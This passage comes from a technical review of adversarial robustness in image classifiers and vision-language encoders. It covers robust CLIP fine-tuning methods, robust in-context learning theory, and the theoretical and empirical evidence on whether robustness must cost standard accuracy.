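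Part of AdvFLYP's advantage comes from the web pictures. PMG-AFT, which adds to TeCoA a penalty for departing from the original CLIP's predictions, beat AdvFLYP by 8 points under PGD on ImageNet. On four other datasets with many of the same kinds of object but different styles or settings, AdvFLYP was ahead by a point on average, so PMG-AFT's robustness evidently depended in part on ImageNet's own pictures. The loss seems to matter too. When Xing and colleagues used another model to caption ImageNet and trained on those captions with the contrastive loss, the result was better than earlier methods but not as good as AdvFLYP.

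Xing and colleagues found TeCoA 11 points more robust than FARE, whereas Wang and colleagues found FARE 11 points more robust. COCO's labels explain some of this difference. Another likely reason is that Xing and colleagues used only two PGD steps in training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that TeCoA works better with ten steps and a different optimiser. Two steps may be especially weak for FARE, because at the start of training the two encoders give the same output for the unmodified picture, so the distance between their outputs is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. In both tests, however, FARE keeps much more standard accuracy.

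The results for TGA-ZSR show why attacks on these models need as much care as attacks on other models. TGA-ZSR trains the encoder to attend to the parts of a picture that match the class name. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) claimed a 23.84% gain in robust accuracy over FARE. In the retest, TGA-ZSR had 37.93% accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack. A drop this large suggests masked gradients. However, the original evaluation also used AutoAttack, and the original model was trained on a smaller dataset, so the retrained version may have had a fault that the original did not.

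All of these robust accuracies are for small budgets. AdvFLYP's average was 21.7% at 2/255 and 5.9% at 4/255, the usual budget for ImageNet. DAFT, which trains a larger network at 4/255, did better at that budget, averaging 23.0% on its own 11 datasets. AdvFLYP may also have lost its lead in standard accuracy among methods that use text. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), from October, reports higher standard accuracy than AdvFLYP and FARE in most of its comparisons.

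### Robustness at no cost?

Lei and colleagues claim that their defence, ZePAD, makes a public encoder robust across many tasks without reducing standard accuracy. It combines three encoders, each with its own head. Two are public encoders with adversarial fine-tuning, and the third learns from the user's own unmodified pictures. Each head's vote counts for more if it is confident. If m is the highest probability it gives any class, its weight is proportional to

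$$m\,e^{3(m-0.5)} .$$

The third encoder is expected to be more confident on ordinary pictures, and the other two on attacked ones. With encoders pretrained and tested on CIFAR-10, average standard accuracy was 93.6% with the defence and 93.3% without it. Accuracy under attack rose from 22.4% to 78.3% with the defence.

The attacker in these tests is much weaker than usual. It designs its images against the public encoder, without access to the finished classifier. In the test that Lei and colleagues call white-box, it also has the second public encoder and the pretraining data, but it still does not attack the three encoders and their heads together.

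The third encoder would be an obvious target for a white-box attacker in the usual sense, since it has had no adversarial training. Suppose a perturbation makes its head 100% confident in the wrong class, while the other two heads are each 60% confident in the right one. The weights are proportional to 4.48, 0.81 and 0.81, so the third encoder gets 73% of the total weight and the classifier is wrong. If the two robust heads were each 90% confident, the classifier would still be right. Running PGD on the complete system would show how often each case occurs. Without such a test, the high robust accuracies are not comparable with those of adversarial training.

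The claim about standard accuracy also needs qualification. In the white-box test, standard accuracy fell by an average of 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and about half a point on two other datasets, but rose on the remaining three, by as much as 21 points. However, ZePAD had an extra encoder trained for the new task, while the undefended baseline relied on a public encoder trained on other pictures. In one experiment without the extra encoder, ZePAD's standard accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 85.0% for the baseline.

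### Adapting from examples without retraining

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can take on a new task without any change to its weights. The user gives it some solved examples and a new question, and it infers the task from the examples. This is called in-context learning. If adversarial pretraining could make the network robust in this setting, users would need only ordinary examples.

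Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proved in October that this is possible for a simple family of tasks. Each task has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs of the form

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma).$$

The d numbers in a are feature strengths, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The matrix U is a random rotation (possibly with a reflection) that differs between tasks, so the network must learn each feature's direction from the examples. An attacker leaves the N examples unchanged but may move the question by up to ε√d in ℓ2 norm. This limit must be smaller than the length of μ, or the attacker could cancel the average difference between the classes.

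The most robust classifier for such a task is linear, with weights U(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. The number τ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. If the features are uncorrelated and feature i has variance λ_i, its weight is

$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau}.$$

Suppose a strong feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and a faint but reliable one has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01. Without an attacker, their weights are 1 and 10, and the classifier is right 92% of the time. An attacker with a budget of 0.51 cuts this to about 1%. For that budget τ is 1, which changes the weights to 0.50 and 0.10. The classifier now depends mainly on the strong feature, and is right 85% of the time without an attack and 69% with one.

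A transformer can compute these weights from its examples. Kumano's proof uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step of an ordinary transformer. The first layer can use the average of yx over the examples, which is close to Uμ. Each further layer can multiply by the average of xxᵀ, which contains the variances. The network can combine the results into the right weights if it has at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the features that distinguish the classes.

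The main theorem concerns a network of at least this depth whose weights minimise the adversarial loss over T pretraining tasks. On a new task, its error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by an amount of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1N .$$

When there are two or more such variances, standard training leaves a fixed gap even with unlimited tasks and examples. With only one variance, changing τ rescales all the weights equally, so the standard classifier is already the most robust.

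The tasks are much more alike than real tasks are. They all share μ, Σ and the attacker's budget, so the network can store the right τ in its weights and only has to learn the rotation. The theorem does not cover a new task with different feature strengths, which would need a different correction. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best weights. Kumano proves that gradient-based training finds them, but only for a two-layer network in which a single matrix is trained.

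Robust predictions can also require more examples. Under certain conditions, one example is enough to bring the standard error within a fixed distance of its minimum, but doing the same for the robust error takes a number of examples that grows with √d.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on two-class tasks built from real images, and tested them on classes absent from pretraining. On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 27.6% to 52.8% and standard accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. The network still had little usable robustness on Tiny ImageNet, because a classifier that always gave the same answer would score about 50% on balanced two-class tasks, with or without an attack.

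## Why would a robust classifier have to be less accurate?

Robust networks usually label fewer unaltered pictures correctly than standard networks of the same design. Better training might close this gap, or the data might make it unavoidable. The strongest argument that it is unavoidable comes from artificial tasks, which are simple enough that researchers can prove what any classifier can and cannot do.

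### One strong feature and 10,000 weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Let p be 0.95, d be 10,000 and η be 0.03.

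A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its sign is wrong only if the noise shifts it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses the average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses the strong feature alone.

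Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.06. Subtracting 0.06y from each weak feature shifts the mean of their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the averaging classifier's accuracy drops to 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is still right 95% of the time.

Using both kinds of feature doesn't solve the problem. The most accurate classifier possible adds up the evidence from all the features. In log-odds, the strong feature contributes 2.9 and the weak features together contribute 18 on average, so the weak features nearly always determine the classifier's prediction. It is right 99.95% of the time without an attack and 0.6% of the time with one.

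Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this conflict. If the attacker's budget is at least 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

When p = 0.95, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% standard accuracy has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches it.

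1. The attack gives the weak features of one class exactly the distribution that the other class has in ordinary data.
2. Consider inputs whose strong feature points to one class while their weak features have the distribution of the other. They make up 5% of ordinary data, where the weak features are right, and 95% of attacked data, where the strong feature is right. Nothing in the input shows which case it is.
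3. If the classifier follows the strong feature on a share q of these inputs, it makes errors on 0.05q of ordinary data and is right on 0.95q of attacked data, which is 19 times as much.
4. In the remaining 5% of attacked data, both kinds of feature point to the wrong class. The classifier can be right there only by contradicting both, and doing so on ordinary data costs far more accuracy than it gains under attack.
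5. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the ordinary error.

The argument does not depend on how the classifier works or how it learned, so neither more data nor a larger network would change its conclusion.

Some experiments with real images fit this picture. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. When they used standard training on only the most predictive pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. Adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy and reduced robustness. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy was 92.2% with a training budget of zero, 89.6% at 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255. This drop would be expected if photographs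 contain useful features of many strengths and a larger budget rules out more of them, but it would also happen if larger budgets simply made training harder.

The theorem applies to photographs only if they contain many faint patterns that together identify the class almost perfectly, and if the attacker's budget is large enough to reverse those patterns. The experiments in which networks learned from mislabelled pictures make this plausible. Even the best robust features must also fail to identify some pictures, so that p is well below 1, and this condition is harder to meet. If visible shapes and colours identified 99.9% of pictures, the theorem would allow a classifier with 99.9% standard and 99.9% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge the common view that people are both accurate and robust, but reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks.

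### Standard error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{robust}}=R_{\text{standard}}+R_{\text{boundary}} .$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% without an attack and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, so its standard error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

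The equation holds for every classifier and doesn't imply a trade-off, since both errors could be small at once. Zhang and colleagues give an example where they can't both be small. The inputs are points on a line divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier with no standard error needs a boundary between every two neighboring stripes, so the attacker can move any point across a boundary, and the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has standard and robust errors of 50%. Photographs would have the same trade-off if the attacker's budget were large enough to turn a real cat picture into a real dog picture, but the closest CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes are more than twice the usual budget apart.

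Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(f(x),f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified picture. The second ignores the label, so it pushes the decision boundary away from the pictures whether or not the network labels them correctly. The method becomes standard training when β is near zero, and favours a network that gives every picture the same answer when β is very large.

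The table shows how β changed the results of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031. Figures are percentages.

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 51.85 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

Each additional point of robust accuracy requires a larger loss of standard accuracy as β grows. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers standard accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, but raising it from 3 to 5 lowers standard accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. The trade-off also depends on the task. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowers standard accuracy by only 0.25.

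These figures come from one method and one network, so they don't show that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. On a larger network, TRADES with β = 1 had 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' method. With β = 6, TRADES had 84.9% and 56.6%. A better method can therefore improve both accuracies, even if each method has its own trade-off.

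### Exact trade-offs for Gaussian data

For some data, one can calculate the best possible trade-off. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two classes that form round Gaussian clouds with means μ and −μ and a variance of 1 in every direction. The share of positive examples is π. Against an ℓ2 attacker whose budget ε is smaller than the length of μ, the most robust classifier answers "positive" when

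$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\Big)\,x\cdot\mu\;>\;\frac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

Setting ε to zero gives the most accurate classifier. If the classes are equally common, the right-hand side is zero and the robust classifier is the same as the most accurate one, so there is no trade-off. If one class is rarer, the robust classifier's boundary has to move away from the most accurate position.

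In one of their examples, μ has length 1, 20% of inputs are positive and ε is 0.5. The most accurate classifier has a threshold of 0.69 along the direction of μ and is right 88.8% of the time without an attack and 79.2% with one. The most robust classifier doubles the threshold to 1.39, which lowers accuracy without an attack to 86.3% but raises accuracy under attack to 81.4%. The attack in effect brings the clouds closer together, and when classes are harder to tell apart, guessing the more common one more often improves accuracy. The robust classifier recognises only 35% of unaltered positive examples, compared with 62% for the most accurate one.

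CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every class, so class imbalance can't explain the loss of accuracy there. But with more than two classes, robustness can also reduce accuracy on a class that lies between others. For example, if three classes form clusters in a row, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the data, the most robust classifier never predicts the middle class.

The choice of norm matters too. An ℓ2 attacker shortens the difference between two round clouds without changing its direction. An ℓ∞ attacker takes up to ε from every coordinate, which can wipe out the small ones. For balanced classes and features with variance 1, a formula in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives the robust accuracy of a linear classifier with weights w as

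$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. No non-linear classifier can do better than the best linear one. The best weights come from reducing each coordinate of μ by ε and setting it to zero if it was smaller than that.

Suppose one feature has mean 2, 10,000 others have mean 0.03, and ε is 0.06. The most accurate classifier uses them all, and has 99.98% standard accuracy but 7.8% robust accuracy. The most robust one uses only the strong feature and has 97.7% and 97.4%. This is close to Tsipras and colleagues' result, but with a strong feature that varies continuously. (Kumano's formula for Gaussian tasks shows that an ℓ2 attacker can also force a trade-off between balanced classes, if the features have different variances.)

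Photographs don't form Gaussian clouds, so these percentages don't apply to them. The mechanism could still apply if some features are faint enough for the attack to erase and the classes overlap once a classifier ignores those features.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives the exact trade-off for a linear model that predicts a number instead of a class. An ℓ2 attacker can shift the prediction by ε times the length of the weight vector, so a shorter weight vector limits the shift. The best compromises between ordinary and robust error are all scaled-down copies of the true weights. Suppose the signal and the noise each have variance 1, and the attacker can shift the true model's prediction by half the signal's standard deviation. The true weights then give a mean squared error of 1.00 without an attack and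 2.05 with one. Scaling them down to about 52% of their original size raises the error without an attack to 1.23 but lowers the error under attack to 1.76, the lowest possible.

This conflict matters less for classification. If a two-class linear classifier has its threshold at zero, halving all its weights doesn't change any of its answers.

Javanmard and colleagues also proved that adversarial training reaches the best trade-off when there are far more training examples than weights. With fewer examples than weights, a moderate amount of adversarial training lowered the ordinary error, because it shrinks the weights, which also reduces overfitting. Tsipras and colleagues saw the same reversal in neural networks, most clearly on MNIST. Adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few training pictures and lowered it when there were more.

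### How far does the boundary have to move?

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, reach a more optimistic conclusion for a much wider range of data. They compare the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label, with the classifier that has the lowest possible robust error. They prove that in any bounded region the two decision boundaries are at most Cε apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most C√ε apart if it has corners. C depends on the data but not on ε. Examples indicate that neither rate can be improved.

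A small shift in the boundary often reduces accuracy only slightly, because the two labels are almost equally probable near the Bayes boundary. In Dobriban and colleagues' example, halving the perturbation budget to 0.25 reduces the loss of standard accuracy from 2.5 percentage points to 0.4.

In high dimensions, though, a boundary can move a short distance and cross most of the data. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, moving the averaging classifier's threshold from 0 to 0.06 shifts its boundary by the attacker's budget. The classifier then mislabels 99.9% of one class, and its overall accuracy is about 50%. Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the task as a problem for linear classifiers that more flexible ones might avoid. The theorem doesn't contradict the new result, because a boundary can be close to the best one and still be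 far less accurate.

The constant C is also a problem for photographs. For a smooth boundary, C grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d if other properties of the data stay fixed. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 dimensions, so dε is about 96 when ε is 8/255. No two pictures can be more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ norm, so the bound is informative only if the remaining factor in C is below about 0.01. An earlier bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)) was much weaker, since that expression is about 0.999 for CIFAR.

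The theorem also assumes that every possible input has some probability and that the more probable label's lead grows steadily with distance from the boundary. Real photographs probably violate the first assumption, since they seem to fill only a thin surface among all possible pixel values. Morris and colleagues prove a version for finite training sets, but their guarantee requires more than (1/ε)^(1.5d) examples. For CIFAR, that number has over 6,900 digits, though fewer examples might be enough in practice.

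### Limits on robustness itself

Other theorems limit how robust any classifier can be, but they don't show that robustness reduces accuracy. They rest on concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. On a high-dimensional sphere, for instance, almost every point lies close to any region that covers half the surface. Even a much smaller region is close to most points, so a classifier that makes a few errors has an error near almost every input.

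Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on two spheres with the same centre, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The classifier has to say which sphere a point is on. They prove that in n dimensions, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})}{\sqrt n}.$$

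With 500 dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most 0.10 for an accuracy of 99% and 0.21 for 99.9999%. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere.

In this task, accuracy and robustness rise together, because the only way to move errors further from most points is to make fewer errors. A perfect classifier exists, since distance from the centre is enough to determine the class, and one type of network learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited data.

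*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves limits of this kind for pictures that a smooth generator makes from random Gaussian vectors. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2018) extends the argument to any concentrated set of inputs.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, work with pictures whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible pictures. For a random picture from that class, they prove that the chance that the classifier mislabels it, or that an ℓ2 change of length ε can make it do so, is at least

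$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Here U is the highest probability density of the class, relative to that of uniform random noise. For noise, U is 1, and at least 93% of pictures would be vulnerable at the usual CIFAR budget of 0.5. But real classes are far more restricted than noise. If every number in a CIFAR picture could vary independently over only half its range, U would be 2^3,072, and the theorem would give no useful bound for budgets below about 18. The bound is weaker still for ℓ∞ attacks. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, not the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

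*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar et al., 2019) also estimated how concentrated real images are. It found that for most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, concentration would allow much more robustness than the best networks had. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its best estimate allowed a robust error of 18.1%. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used a better search and lowered this to 6.3%. Concentration alone would therefore permit at least 93.7% robust accuracy, 20 points more than the best network on RobustBench.

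That is strong evidence that concentration isn't what limits today's networks, but it doesn't show that anyone could train such a classifier, because the calculation builds the classifier by taking the correct label of every picture and choosing where to put a small set of errors. The calculation also ignores how the labels are arranged among the pictures, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues is essential for finding the true limit.

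## Is the conflict in the images or in the way networks are trained?

Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness conflict in an artificial task where thousands of weak features together determine the label. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that photographs do not create the same conflict. They measured how far apart photographs with different labels are, and concluded that a classifier for them could be both accurate and robust.

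### How far apart are the classes?

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can make two images identical only if they are at most 2ε apart. The table gives the distance between the closest images with different labels, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues left out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

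| Dataset | Twice the budget | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Given such gaps, a robust classifier is easy to describe. It chooses the class whose nearest possible picture is closest to the input. Suppose that different classes are always at least 2r apart. An attack smaller than r leaves a cat picture less than r from the cats and more than r from the dogs, so the classifier still answers "cat". If no two possible pictures from different classes are closer than the closest such pair in the CIFAR-10 training set, r is 0.106, or 27 brightness levels, while the usual attacker is limited to 8.

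In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) calculate the lowest error that any classifier could have on a sample of two classes. They count unavoidable errors with a graph like the one for encoders, but link two images of different classes if the images themselves are at most 2ε apart. For one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the lowest possible error stayed at zero for ℓ∞ budgets up to 0.2, more than six times the usual budget.

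Both results describe a finite sample, and a sample can be well separated even if the task has a trade-off. Inputs in Tsipras and colleagues' task have 10,000 noisy features. Among 60,000 such inputs, even the closest pair with different labels would differ by about 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06. The sample would easily pass both tests, yet no classifier for that task can have both 99% standard accuracy and more than 19% robust accuracy.

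When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels, the closest training pair with different labels was still 0.125 apart, twice the distance an attacker can bridge. A perfectly accurate and robust classifier therefore exists for these random labels too, although nobody could learn to predict the random label of a new picture.

The measurements rule out the simplest kind of conflict, in which the attacker can turn a real cat picture into a real dog picture. They don't show whether the visible features of a new photograph are enough to identify it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy on all possible pictures, but they expect that pictures of different classes are rarely close together.

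### Fitting the pictures and learning from them

To check that a real network could represent a robust classifier, Yang and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 training and test images together. It labelled 100.00% of the test images correctly without an attack and 99.99% under attack. Because the network was trained on the test images, these results don't measure its performance on new ones, but they show that the architecture is flexible enough to fit all 60,000.

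Adversarial training without the test pictures still fitted the training set. The network labelled 99.8% of the training pictures correctly without an attack and 93.5% under ten steps of PGD. On the test pictures, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. A standard network labelled 93.8% of the test pictures correctly without an attack, so the adversarially trained network lost accuracy almost entirely on pictures it hadn't seen.

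Yang and colleagues infer that the conflict comes from current training methods. Results with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, partly support this. Adding dropout to TRADES with β = 6 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and standard accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. But a large gap between training and test accuracy could also appear in a task with an unavoidable trade-off, because a flexible network can still memorise its training examples. A better test is whether the loss of accuracy shrinks as the number of training images grows.

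### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need far more examples than standard learning, even when a classifier with almost perfect standard and robust accuracy exists. Suppose an input has 10,000 features. Each has mean 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, and the class with the positive mean can differ from feature to feature. The noise in each feature has variance 1, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1, which is too little to reverse the difference between the class means.

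A learner can build a linear classifier from a single labelled example by using the example's feature values as weights. These weights are mostly noise, but they agree slightly with the true means, and over 10,000 features this adds up to a classifier that is right more than 99.9% of the time without an attack. Its score favours the correct answer by 400 on average. An attacker can reduce this margin by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 814, so the classifier almost always fails under attack.

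Averaging ten examples leaves the lead at about 400 but removes much of the noise from the weights, so the attacker can subtract only about 301. The classifier is then right 99.6% of the time under attack. No other use of a single example would solve the problem. If the means come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2, the best robust accuracy achievable from one example is about 57%, according to a formula that Bhagoji and colleagues derived.

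In Schmidt and colleagues' setting, one example is enough for high standard accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) finds a similar difference for classes that a flat boundary can separate. Any such boundary gives perfect accuracy, but if the attacker's budget is as large as the gap between the classes allows, only one is robust. Finding it requires examples near the edges of the classes, and how many depends on the number of features. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the main difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the importance of the amount of training data.

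### How correct extra examples can lower accuracy

A shortage of data more easily explains low robust accuracy than a fall in standard accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) showed how adversarial training can lower standard accuracy even if every perturbed example has the correct label and a perfect classifier exists.

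A regression task with two features shows the mechanism. The correct output equals the first feature, and the second is irrelevant. Both features happen to be zero in the training data. Standard training picks the smallest weights that fit, so it gives both features a weight of 0. If the first feature has variance 1 in ordinary data, the mean squared error is 1.

Now suppose that robust training adds the perturbed input (1, 1) with its correct output, 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 and 0.5. If the second feature has variance 11 in ordinary data, the error rises to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3. The new example was correct, but it didn't show which feature determines the output, and the learner put half the weight on the wrong one.

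Unlabelled data can fix this. Robust self-training uses a standard model to label extra inputs, then trains a robust model to fit both those labels and the perturbed examples. In the toy task, the unlabelled inputs show that the second feature varies widely, so putting weight on it would move predictions far from the standard model's. The best weights become 11/12 and 1/12, and the error falls to 0.08, below that of standard training. Raghunathan and colleagues prove for linear regression that the method never makes the standard error worse than without the perturbed examples. They also found that the gap in standard accuracy between standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 narrowed with more labelled pictures.

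### What extra pictures achieved

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 unlabelled images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The added images came from the much larger collection that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. The researchers labelled them with a standard network, then trained a robust network on the combined set. On RobustBench, that network has 89.7% standard accuracy and 59.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES, with a slightly larger network and no extra images, had 84.9% standard and 53.1% robust accuracy.

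*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the extra photographs with images generated by a diffusion model. Trained with 20 million of these images, a network of the same design as Carmon and colleagues' reached 92.4% standard and 67.3% robust accuracy. Both figures are more than seven points higher than those for TRADES trained without extra data, so most of the standard accuracy TRADES lost on CIFAR-10 was not a necessary loss for its level of robustness.

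The diffusion model that generated the pictures had learned from the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, so it added no new photographs. The original dataset must therefore have held information that adversarial training had failed to use, and the shortage of data is at least partly a weakness of the learning method.

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) shows that in some simple models, the difference between robust and standard classifiers can widen at first as the training set grows. This fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images but reduced it when there were more. So a trend over a small range of dataset sizes is a poor guide to what would happen with unlimited data.

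### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, longer training can make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the learning rate first drops and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. By stopping at the peak, they matched nearly all the gains claimed for newer training methods. Comparing a new method with a network trained past its peak therefore exaggerates the new method's benefit.

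In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trace much of this decline to training pictures that networks often get wrong. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network misclassified them during training. Standard training on only the 10,000 hardest pictures reached 77.6% test accuracy, almost the same as the 78.5% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest pictures reached only 19.9% standard and 8.7% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% and 39.6% for the easiest.

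The hard pictures evidently contain patterns that help classify new pictures but that a robust network can't use. A network can still fit the hard pictures by memorising them. When the 5,000 hardest were in the training set, an adversarially trained network could get up to 100% of them right under attack, but it got almost none right when they were left out.

Removing 10,000 hard images during training raised robust accuracy from 51.8% to 53.4% and lowered standard accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. This looks like the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues describe, but within a single dataset. Some images seem to have few visible features that a robust network can recognise, at least when it is trained on 50,000 examples. A network trained on more data might learn to recognise them, so the experiment cannot show that these images lack robust features altogether.

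### Are the networks too small or too simple?

Another explanation, from Nakkiran (2019) in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, is that a simple classifier may be unable to achieve both accuracy and robustness on a task where a more complex one could.

Suppose each input has 10,000 features that are either +1 or −1, and each feature matches the label 52% of the time. A classifier that adds them up is right more than 99.9% of the time, with an average margin of 400. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.1 can reduce that margin by 1,000, so the classifier almost always fails. A more complex classifier that first rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 is unaffected by the attack, so it is both accurate and robust.

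Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimate how many weights a smooth network needs. For n training examples with d dimensions and some noise in the labels, they prove that a network with p weights that fits the data more closely than the noise allows must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

A network with a smaller Lipschitz constant is smoother. Fitting the labels of n training images takes roughly n weights, but fitting them smoothly takes roughly nd, where d is the number of input values per image. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so by this estimate its Lipschitz constant must be at least √(154/11), or about 3.7, times the minimum for a network with 154 million weights.

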